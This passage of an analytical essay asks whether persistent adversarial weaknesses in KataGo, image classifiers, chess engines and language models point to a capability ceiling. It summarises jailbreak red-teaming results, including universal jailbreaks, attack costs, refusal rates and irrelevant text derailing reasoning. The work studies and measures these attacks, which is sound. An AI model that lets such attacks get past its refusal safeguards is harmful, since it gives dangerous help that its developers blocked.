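The May 2024 network wasn't KataGo's strongest, even at the time. Larger networks came out that month, but Tseng and colleagues would have had to rework their software to attack them. According to KataGo's training log, outside contributors supplied two strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the project released its first official version to support transformers on 29 July. Self-play began switching to transformers in late August. By mid-September the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer, and the developers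 thought training problems were still holding transformers back.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on ring positions, or to have trained an attacker against them. Their ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come from games between KataGo networks. Wu has said KataGo now gets the vast majority of the known ring positions right, but the May 2024 network also did well against known attacks.

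The new transformers may be less vulnerable, because they are much stronger than the small one Tseng and colleagues built and KataGo has had more time to collect ring positions. But they may still share the weakness, since that small transformer failed in the same way as the convolutional networks and KataGo's training still consists mostly of self-play. Only an adaptive attack, trained against the new networks, could settle the question, and attackers from 2024 would be a poor substitute.

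### Training that aims at equilibrium

If self-play is the cause, a different way of choosing opponents might help. A program that came close to an equilibrium strategy would have no large weakness to exploit.

One family of methods keeps a population of strategies instead of a single opponent. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a well-known example. At each step it works out the equilibrium of a smaller game in which the players may use only strategies already in the pool. It then trains a new strategy to beat that equilibrium and adds it to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, starting with only rock, the steps are:

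| Strategies in the pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best reply | Expected payoff of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Any move | 0 |

Simple self-play would go from scissors back to rock. PSRO stops because its pool still contains rock and paper, and the mixture of all three has an exploitability of 0. But in Go, finding each best reply requires a training run like the attacking program's, which took thousands of GPU-days, and the pool might need very many such replies. The nine-round experiment resembles a short PSRO run, and training the attackers already took more compute than any other part.

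Another family of methods changes how a single program learns. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, trains with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. The penalty stops the program from endlessly adjusting to its own latest weaknesses. The method periodically replaces the reference with the current strategy, so the penalty doesn't keep the program from reaching the true equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues note that this approach scaled to Stratego, whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. They think PSRO or DeepNash's method might discover and remove weaknesses like the ring, but they didn't try either.

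Recent measurements come from much smaller games. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares DeepNash's method with one that uses the running average of all the learner's past strategies as the reference. Savcı estimates exploitability by freezing a trained program and training a new opponent against it. At standard settings, the opponent scored about −11.3 against the running-average method and −11.1 against DeepNash's, a difference well within the noise. Lower scores mean a program is harder to exploit. On a set of games that included Connect Four and Othello, both methods were far more robust than those with a fixed reference or none.

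These methods can also fail if the reference lags too far behind, because it then pulls the learner back towards an outdated strategy that is easy to exploit. In one comparison where both methods had the same average lag, this happened in 10 of 40 runs with DeepNash's method and none of 40 with the running average. Replacing the reference more often would have prevented it. Savcı is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, so other groups still need to check the numbers.

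Savcı reports that the running average helped only in games where ordinary self-play cycles between strategies. The ring weakness in Go may not come from such cycling, because KataGo's self-play hardly ever produced large rings and so had no ring strategies to cycle between. A method that only reduces cycling could therefore leave the weakness in place, while a population that includes dedicated exploiters would probably find it, as the attacking program did. This is a guess until someone tests both methods at full scale.

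### Whether robustness has a ceiling of its own

Go programs might stay vulnerable because nobody finds a practical way to make them robust. There is a stronger argument for a limit on image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove that in some problems a classifier can't be both very accurate and very robust, no matter how it learns or how much data it has.

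Their example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one robust feature, which matches the correct class with probability *p* and which the attacker can't reverse. It also has many weak features, each leaning slightly towards the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right answer about 51% of the time, but their sum is right more than 99.8% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction makes them look exactly like those of the other class.

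If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, the theorem says that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For example, if *p* = 0.95, the robust feature points to the wrong class in 50 of 1,000 inputs, where it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only ten mistakes on the 1,000 inputs. It is most robust if all ten are among those 50, and even then it sides with the robust feature in only 20% of conflicts.

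Now the attacker reverses the weak features of all 1,000 inputs. In 950 of them, the robust feature is right and the weak features are wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish these from the earlier conflicts, so it follows the robust feature 20% of the time and gets 190 right. In the other 50, all the features point to the wrong class, so the classifier gets them all wrong. Its robust accuracy is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%, which matches the formula (0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19).

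With *p* = 0.95, the cap falls quickly as the required accuracy rises:

| Standard accuracy of at least | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that used only the robust feature would score 95% on both ordinary and robust accuracy. Any further gain in ordinary accuracy has to come from the weak features, and relying on them gives an attacker control over the output. This puts a ceiling on robustness but not on ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cares only about ordinary accuracy can keep improving it.

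The theorem assumes that no robust information identifies the class with accuracy above *p*, that the attacker can completely reverse the weak features, and that reversing them leaves the correct label unchanged. If *p* were 1, a classifier could rely on the robust feature alone and be perfect on both measures.

Go doesn't meet these assumptions. In the theorem, the attacker makes an input from one class look like an input from the other, so no classifier could tell them apart. An attacker in Go can only play legal moves, and KataGo always receives the actual board position, which contains everything needed to judge a ring correctly. Tseng and colleagues gave this lack of a fundamental trade-off as one reason to expect robustness to be easier in Go than elsewhere. Robustness would only use up network capacity, which a larger network could supply.

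Real pictures fall between the theorem and Go. People recognise them without using patterns too faint to see, so there must be robust features that work very well. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) investigated how close scaling can bring classifiers to human robustness. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker make a tiny change to every pixel. They trained every classifier adversarially, varied its size and the amount and quality of its training data, and fitted curves to the results.

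Robustness rose with scale. Their best classifier withstood a standard set of attacks on about 74% of pictures, three percentage points more than the previous record. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is about 94%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such classifiers, while the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all of them right. A different method later in 2024 raised the robust figure to about 75%. Ordinary classifiers score close to zero under these attacks, so adversarial training gives up a little accuracy for a lot of robustness, as the theorem would suggest.

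The fitted curves also level off, at about 90%, and they approach that level so slowly that Bartoldson and colleagues consider it impractical to get much further by scale alone. The researchers then showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best classifier, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% as well. The attack had changed what some of the pictures showed, so their original labels were no longer right. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from incorrect labels in the test, and no classifier could close that part by recognising pictures more accurately.

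## What jailbreaks across model generations show

Jailbreaks have kept working across several generations of language models, just as the ring attack kept working through several rounds of KataGo's training against it. Both cases seem to fit premise 1, since the systems improved but the weakness remained. How much jailbreaks add to the argument for a ceiling depends on what fails when a jailbreak works.

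### Failed tasks and failed restrictions

In a task failure, a system does badly at something its developers trained it to do well, as KataGo does with rings. In a restriction failure, it does something its developers tried to block. Correctly answering a forbidden chemistry question is a restriction failure but not a task failure.

One way to tell these apart is to compare the attacked system with a similar one that has no restriction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes this comparison. Staff at the institute, a government body, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a given model across a range of malicious requests. The answers they extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a successful attack leaves the model about as competent as if nobody had restricted it.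 No such comparison exists for KataGo, because no restriction was involved when it lost its rings.

The attacks also have different goals. The program that Wang and colleagues trained could win only if KataGo played badly. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually wants good answers, so they look for inputs that get past the restriction without reducing the model's skill. Jailbreaks are therefore poor evidence that a model's competence is shallow. Good answers from a jailbroken model don't prove that its competence is deep either, since nobody was trying to make the model answer badly.

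Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Anthropic's more capable Claude models lost less of their benchmark performance when jailbroken, with an average loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. This weakens the argument that jailbreaks show a model's skill to be shallow. If the skill depended on familiar conditions, a jailbreak's strange conditions should disrupt it, and there would be no particular reason for the disruption to shrink as models improved. The remaining loss is still a task failure, but one the attacker would rather avoid, so it doesn't measure how far an input designed to disrupt the model could reduce its performance.

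Restriction failures also give no support to premise 4, that average-case performance must eventually stop rising. A jailbreak exposes a weakness in a model's ability to refuse requests, which is separate from its ability to answer them, so a model that never refused anything could still get better at chemistry every year.

### Whether refusing is a task too

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak could count as a failure at a trained task. The model would then be missing the concept of a harmful request. Someone who understands why a request is dangerous will recognise it in an unfamiliar form. A model that refuses one version and answers another may have learned only what such requests usually look like, much as KataGo seems to have learned only what groups of stones usually look like.

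This is partly right. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) cites earlier work that traces jailbreaks to two causes. Sometimes safety training doesn't generalise to a new kind of input, which resembles the ring blunder. At other times the model's training goals conflict, for example when being helpful is at odds with being harmless. The model may then recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, so the answer isn't evidence that it misunderstood.

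In many systems, the part that fails is a filter around the model rather than the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands material that a weaker filter doesn't. The weakness then exists because the model has become more competent than the filter, which is nearly the opposite of the model's competence being shallow.

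The institute also reports that people can cheaply remove the trained refusals from models whose weights are public. This suggests that refusing is separable from the rest of what the model knows. Jailbreaks may well show that models have a shallow grasp of which requests are harmful, but such models can still understand chemistry very well.

### A model misled by irrelevant text

An attack that makes a model answer incorrectly is a closer match for the Go attack. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted unhelpful text into those steps and let the model continue from there. The text was empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated or slightly altered question, or a flawed attempt at the right question.

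They used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Their main tests covered five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model averaged above 70% accuracy without unhelpful text. Every kind of unhelpful text lowered the scores, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

This is a task failure, but it differs from KataGo's. When the researchers asked whether a piece of irrelevant text addressed the question, the large models almost always answered correctly, yet they still followed the text when it appeared in their own reasoning. In Firestone's terms, the models have the competence but fail in performance, whereas KataGo lacks the equivalent knowledge of rings.

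The researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures by the largest model, all from tests with a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the unrelated problem. It checked its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked only the steps of the problem it was working on and never detected that this was the wrong problem. It did detect this in 16 of the successes. In nine others, it returned to the right question while writing its final answer, and the remaining five were lucky guesses.

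Telling the models in advance to find and correct their mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the inserted text with a sentence that prompted them to think again helped more, especially after reasoning that contained errors. Even then, they reached at most about half of their score on the same questions without the inserted text.

Larger models did worse on one of these tests. After a short irrelevant passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed similar patterns. So a weakness at the task itself can persist or get worse as models grow. The larger models still did better without the interference, so average-case performance rose while this kind of robustness fell, which counts against premise 4.

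These were fairly small models by the standards of 2026. Yang and colleagues couldn't run the test on the leading closed models of the time because their developers don't give outsiders access to the models' reasoning. It is an open question whether today's strongest models would follow an irrelevant passage in the same way.

### What has persisted

Premise 1 could mean that some jailbreak always exists, that the same jailbreaks keep working, or that attackers still succeed as often with the same effort. These claims need separate evidence.

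#### Some successful attack

The evidence that some jailbreak exists is strong. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. These findings, released in December 2025 (UK government, 2025), cover models released up to that October. The institute has not posted a second edition since, but in February 2026 it announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

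In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked. The finding therefore applies to the safeguards before the last changes.

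Later results are less uniform. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR AI, July 2026) compares the safeguards of four leading models. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts based on known types of attack. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

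The headline results assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR AI deliberately left out some attacks, so those two models may still have universal jailbreaks. For some models, expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

#### The same technique

Individual techniques have not lasted as well, at least against developers who respond to them. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. It broke the earlier one by exploiting a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new attack for the later one. OpenAI tests new models against the jailbreaks it found in previous rounds to check that the old fixes still work.

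Old techniques still work where developers haven't applied the known defences. FAR AI reports that some successful attacks on the weaker models used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers already defend against in their products.

Attackers kept beating KataGo with rings even after its developers trained it specifically on them, whereas attackers have had to switch to new methods against the best-defended language models. The pattern in language models is closer to Wu's broader worry about Go, that people can fix each known mistake while some untested combination always remains.

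#### The same success for the same effort

The institute needed 10 minutes of expert time to break the earlier of the two systems it tested and over 7 hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The table lists these figures alongside later figures.

| Tester | System | Type of request | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
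|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unnamed system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| FAR AI, 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Several high-risk domains | $58 |
| FAR AI, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several high-risk domains | Under $300 |
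| FAR AI, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Several high-risk domains | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

These rows can't be read as a trend. The six-hour test of GPT-5.5 used different requests from the seven-hour test, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had got slightly worse. FAR AI's dollar figures are what it would cost to find an attack with its own tools, and nobody has a rate for converting them into hours of expert time.

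The fortyfold increase also comes from comparing two systems, and the institute doesn't name them or say whether the same company built both. FAR AI found a gap of more than a hundredfold between models available at the same time, so much of the fortyfold gap could be due to who built the systems rather than six months of progress. Real progress is still plausible, because the institute says several companies had added new safety training and real-time monitoring and were putting more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

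Progress was much slower outside biology. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also described open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. His figures come from the institute's own testing, so they add detail to its report but don't independently confirm it.

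Expert hours may also become a worse measure over time. Once attackers automate part of the search, the human time needed for a jailbreak can fall even if the safeguards haven't changed.

### How to read a refusal rate

Developers usually report how often a model refuses rather than how long it takes to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques that make the model itself more robust.

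Sol is one of the two models that FAR AI failed to break, yet attacks succeeded in 41% of OpenAI's tests of it. The two groups used different attacks, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI also presents its figures as a measure of the model's own refusals, while FAR AI attacked the whole system, including any filters and monitors. This fits the institute's view that such additional layers account for much of the recent progress.

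The choice of prompts also favours the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that programs instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, which also cover biology and violence. Suppose two models are equally robust, with 10% of all prompts jailbreaking each one, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If the testers keep only the prompts that jailbreak the older model, it will refuse none of them, while the newer one will refuse 90%. OpenAI's selection was far less strict, and the company acknowledges that low scores for the older models are to be expected. Still, some of Astra's lead could come from the selection.

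To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacking program that had played no part in Astra's training. Astra also did better than its predecessors in a separate test where attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns. This test is closer to the adaptive attacks on KataGo, although adapting during a conversation isn't the same as training for weeks against the finished model.

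That second test also takes repeated attempts into account. For a budget of *n* attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had the same independent probability *r* of ending in a refusal, the model would withstand all of them with probability

$$r^n$$

The next table uses the refusal rates of Sol and Astra and two higher rates. The calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI's rates are averages over many different requests.

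| Refusal rate per attempt | Chance of withstanding 10 attempts | Chance of withstanding 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.5% | Practically 0 |
| 91.5% | 41% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Raising the refusal rate from 59% to 91.5% helps a lot against someone who tries once or twice, but much less against someone who can try 50 times without consequences. The refusal rate is still an average, even when every prompt in the test is an attack. In practice, the number of attempts matters as much as the rate, and companies can limit attempts by detecting and banning people who keep trying.

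### Model size and safety training

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak, as they should be if capability brings robustness even without extra safety work. It compared how well models withstood attacks from a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

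This comparison mixes models from companies that put very different amounts of work into safety, which could hide an effect of capability or create the appearance of one. A cleaner test would vary model size and keep training the same. Yang and colleagues came closer to this by testing models of different sizes within the same family on 200 harmful requests. They found that the effect of size depended on where the hostile text appeared. In one family, larger models were more robust to hostile text in the user's message, but in each of three families, the smallest model was the most robust to hostile text in the model's reasoning.

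Niloy and Rahaman tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 250 prompts each. They conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness. However, the correlation between size and the attackers' success rate was −0.64, so the larger models tended to be harder to break. With only seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

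Their result also depends on what counts as a success. They counted answers that a language model had judged only partly harmful, which gave an overall success rate of 29.1%. Only 2.6% of answers were rated fully harmful. Ranking the seven models by this stricter measure turns the correlation positive, at about 0.32, so the larger models look slightly easier to break. The researchers had not yet validated the judge against human ratings, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge was also one of the seven models tested.

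Scoring errors can make model generations look more different than they are. An earlier scoring method in the same study searched for standard refusal phrases and counted most other answers as successful attacks. The program recognised only straight apostrophes, but many of Llama 3.1's refusals had curly ones. By this method, the success rate rose from 16.8% for Llama 3 to 40.8% for Llama 3.1, both Meta models with 8 billion parameters. With the language model as judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

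Models of the same size can differ far more than that. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both have about 7 billion parameters, but by the broader measure the attackers succeeded 62% of the time against Mistral and 29% against Qwen. Something other than size must explain the gap. Safety training is an obvious candidate, though the study didn't isolate its effect.

Niloy and Rahaman tested a simple defence, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. It cut successful attacks from 10 to 2 out of 20 for Mistral-7B, and from 9 to 1 out of 20 for Llama 3.1. These counts come from the faulty scoring method, and the researchers didn't measure whether the instruction also made the models refuse harmless requests.

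Results for larger systems are consistent with this. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money companies put into developing and testing them. FAR AI credits more than a year of steady investment for the two strongest systems in its comparison. OpenAI's comparison is less informative because Astra had new safety training and was also more capable than Sol, and either difference could have contributed to the result.

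Whether premise 3 holds for jailbreaks therefore depends on what counts as development of the same kind. Work on safeguards has made attacks take more effort, in some cases many times more, but making models more capable has not reliably made them harder to jailbreak. FAR AI goes further and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is a fair conclusion about known attacks, since other developers already defend against them, but it is much less certain for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The attack that took the institute over seven hours was new.

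## Whether capability kept rising while the weaknesses persisted

According to premise 4, a system that lacks the concept must eventually stop improving. The premise doesn't specify when, but the record can at least show whether systems stopped improving in the years after someone found their weakness.

| System | When the weakness became known | Average-case performance since | Whether the weakness remains |
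|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Late 2022 | Rose | Yes in mid-2024, apparently untested since |
| Image classifiers | December 2013 | Rose until the standard test had little room left | Yes, though adversarial training reduces it |
| Chess engines | By early 2008 | Rose by hundreds of Elo points | Partly, but it no longer helps people win matches |
| Language models | Around the end of 2022 | Rose | Yes, though some systems now take far more effort to break |

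### KataGo from 2022 to 2026

KataGo's developers changed its network several times after the ring attack became known. In January 2023 they released a new design that was about as strong as their largest earlier network but ran faster. The bigger networks of May 2024 were "by far the strongest nets so far on a per-visit basis", according to KataGo's training log, and in early tests they also seemed stronger in equal time. The top-rated network in September 2026, a transformer, was also the newest, which would be unlikely if progress had stopped years earlier.

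The ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. David Wu, KataGo's creator, writing as lightvector in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, warns against overinterpreting them, since only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The scale starts at 0 for random play, so a network's rating of about 13,200 can't be compared with the top human's 3845, which is on a different scale. If new games between very weak old networks reduced an early gap by 50 points, every later network's rating would drop by 50, even though none had become weaker.

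Even the differences are reliable only between networks of similar strength. If one network is rated 1,150 points above another, the formula implies that it would win about 750 games for every loss, but nobody has measured this, because the rating system added up smaller gaps. Winning three games for every loss corresponds to about 191 points, so a gap of 1,150 points is like a chain of six steps in which each network beats the next 3 to 1 (3⁶ = 729). If strength isn't fully transitive, the total may be wrong for the networks at the two ends.

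KataGo also rates its networks at equal visits, which favours large, slow ones. Suppose a new network scores 200 points higher than an old one but takes twice as long per visit. Doubling the speed adds roughly 200 points, so the two would be about level given equal time.

The ratings also don't show whether KataGo still misjudges rings. A complete fix could add a tenth of a percentage point to its win rate, which is worth only about 0.7 Elo points in an even match. One network in lightvector's thread had a margin of error of 12.4 points after 3,292 games. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 0.7 would take about a million games.

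A slowdown in the ratings wouldn't necessarily point to a ceiling either. Wu's rule of thumb is that Elo rises with the logarithm of the amount of learning. If each doubling of the training data adds 100 points, a program that produces the same amount of data every year gains 100 points in its second year, 58 in its third and 19 in its eighth. KataGo's current run had produced about 106 million training games by September 2026 and was adding around 408,000 a week. At that rate, the next doubling would take five years. Better designs can speed up progress, as the transformers did.

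The attacks on KataGo showed that adversarial policies can beat superhuman systems. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that in 2020 researchers had used such policies against simulated humanoids that performed below human level, so limited skill might have explained the earlier result. KataGo's later networks show that getting stronger doesn't automatically make a system more robust. The May 2024 network was stronger than the December 2023 one and had trained on more ring positions. At 65,536 visits, the attacker that builds a larger ring beat the December network in 35% of games and the May network in 56%. The May network was therefore still vulnerable after five more months of progress, though the figures don't mean that it was easier to exploit in general, because Tseng and colleagues had trained this attacker against it.

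Games against people would be a useful check on ratings that come only from KataGo's own networks. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the gap between the best players and the best Go programs has kept widening since 2016, but gives no measurement. Shin Jin-seo's July 2026 match can't show a trend, because he hadn't played an earlier version of KataGo in an official match under the same conditions.

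### Image classifiers since 2013

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013. The best-known test of image classifiers at the time was the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. The winning program's error rate fell from about 12% in 2013 to about 2% in 2017, the contest's last year.

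The winning classifiers improved without adversarial training, and classifiers of this kind are still easy to fool.

Scores on ImageNet have since levelled off. This is evidence of the ceiling that premise 4 predicts only if the test could still have detected an improvement. It became less able to do so as scores rose, because some of the photographs show several objects or have the wrong label, and a classifier can't reliably gain points on those by recognising objects better.

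### Anti-computer chess

Chess programs had a well-known weakness in blocked positions, where locked pawns keep the pieces from getting through and extra material may be worth very little. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, February 2008) contains a reader's account of how the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this weakness online. Nakamura gave up pieces to block the position, then drew under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw once each player has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

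The computer had a rating of 3600 and Nakamura 3300. The Elo formula gives his expected score per game as

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{300/400}} \approx 0.15$$

A draw counts as 0.5, so Nakamura gained rating points from each one. The reader suspected that he had "found a flaw in the computer's evaluation algorithm".

Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes a 2008 game, with three minutes per side, in which Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine at the time. He closed the position and twice offered a rook for a bishop or knight. Rybka then took too many risks trying to avoid a fifty-move draw, and lost.

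Rybka had similar trouble against grandmaster Vadim Milov in an eight-game match described in ChessBase's *the milov vs rybka handicap match*. In one game, Rybka started a pawn down and the position closed up early. Milov slowly built an attack on the kingside while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late to respond. Of the two games where Milov's only advantage was playing White, he lost one and drew the other.

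Chess engines kept improving after 2008, when the best engine in the world didn't account for the fact that a blocked position can make extra material useless, which many club players understand. That weakness would have made the four-premise argument look plausible at the time. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky gives Stockfish 5 a rating of 3290 and writes that even Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, would "stand no chance" in a short match against it on decent hardware.

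In 2014 Nakamura played Stockfish with help from an older version of Rybka, rated about 200 points below Stockfish. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports that Stockfish won each part of the match by 1.5 to 0.5, although it had no opening book or tables of solved endgames. Its two wins took 147 and 97 moves.

Some of these gains came from the same kind of engine that Nakamura had beaten. According to Stockfish's developers, version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, and it still used a hand-written evaluation function. They added a neural network later, in August 2020. Stockfish 17 was up to 46 points stronger than version 16, and it could produce analysis of about the same quality as version 14's at least six times faster.

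Engines can still misjudge some blocked positions, showing a large advantage that they can never turn into a win. This rarely helps a human now, because reaching such a position requires surviving the rest of the game against an opponent that makes very few mistakes. Nakamura could do that in 2008 because he was one of the best fast players in the world.

The ring attack is different because the attacker can play badly elsewhere and still win. Greater overall strength can therefore protect a program from a weakness that only a strong opponent can reach, but it helps much less against one that a weak opponent can set up. Chess engines improved while they had the weakness, which counts against premise 4. Their record also shows that a weakness can lose most of its practical importance without anyone removing it completely.

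### Language models from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

People were jailbreaking chatbots before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Two measures track AI capability since then. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software and related technical work.

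| Model | Date | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The index scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The first two time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the later ones come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

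The index rose by about 41 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, with the last 17 coming in 13 months, so it shows no sign of slowing. The time horizon grew more than 250-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. METR's March 2026 correction to its method cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall growth. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If its next few results stayed near 16 hours, the test's limit might be the reason, as with ImageNet.

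Jailbreaks still work. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), most fixed attacks no longer worked, but attacks that adapted to the model's answers were far more effective.

This case has the fastest measured progress of the four but is the weakest test of premise 4, because a jailbreak is usually a restriction failure rather than a sign that the model lacks a concept it needs for its other work. The Go and chess cases are better tests because the weaknesses there made the systems lose games.

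### Forecasts of a stall

To test the ceiling argument fairly as a forecast, we need to find people who predicted a stall and gave adversarial weakness as a reason. Such predictions are hard to find. Many people have predicted that AI progress would slow because of limited data, money or computing power, but whether they were right doesn't bear on this argument.

Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* comes closest. It suggested that making models larger might already be bringing diminishing returns. It cited a classifier that labelled an apple as an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it, a very simple adversarial attack. But this was one of many examples of unreliability, and the essay didn't name a score that future systems would fail to reach.

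The essay's title was a poor forecast of capability. GPT-4 came out a year later, and both measures in the table have risen steeply since. The essay's complaint that such systems make strange mistakes has held up much better.

People who wrote about the Go attacks mostly made the safer forecast that the weakness would last. In February 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raised the possibility, without predicting it, that someone could always train a new attacker "no matter how many problems you fix". That was true in every test up to mid-2024, but it remains an open question for 2026 networks.

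Tseng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the difficulty of building robust systems "may not be resolved by scaling up average-case capabilities" and adding simple defences. This has held up so far. Models have become much more capable since then, but their gains in resistance to jailbreaks seem to have come mostly from deliberate work on safeguards. Gleave told Scientific American that the vulnerabilities would be difficult to eliminate, and this has also held up, though two years is a short time to judge by.

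None of these successes supports premise 4. The researchers were right that fragility would last while capability rose, but premise 4 is true only if lasting fragility eventually stops that rise.

### How much persistence should count

A weakness that survives for years is strong evidence of a basic flaw only if it would have been unlikely to survive without one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a performance ceiling is close enough to matter within a few years. If there is such a ceiling, they expect the weakness to persist with probability 0.95. If there isn't, they still expect it to persist with probability 0.85. When it does persist, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a ceiling:

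$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.19}{0.87} \approx 22\%$$

Now suppose that performance stays flat for two years instead. They give this a probability of 0.6 if there is a ceiling and 0.05 if there isn't:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.12}{0.16} = 75\%$$

The weaknesses are likely to persist whether or not there is a capability ceiling, so their persistence is only weak evidence of one. It is about 1.1 times as likely with a ceiling as without. Two years with no rise in capability is stronger evidence, because it is 12 times as likely with a ceiling.

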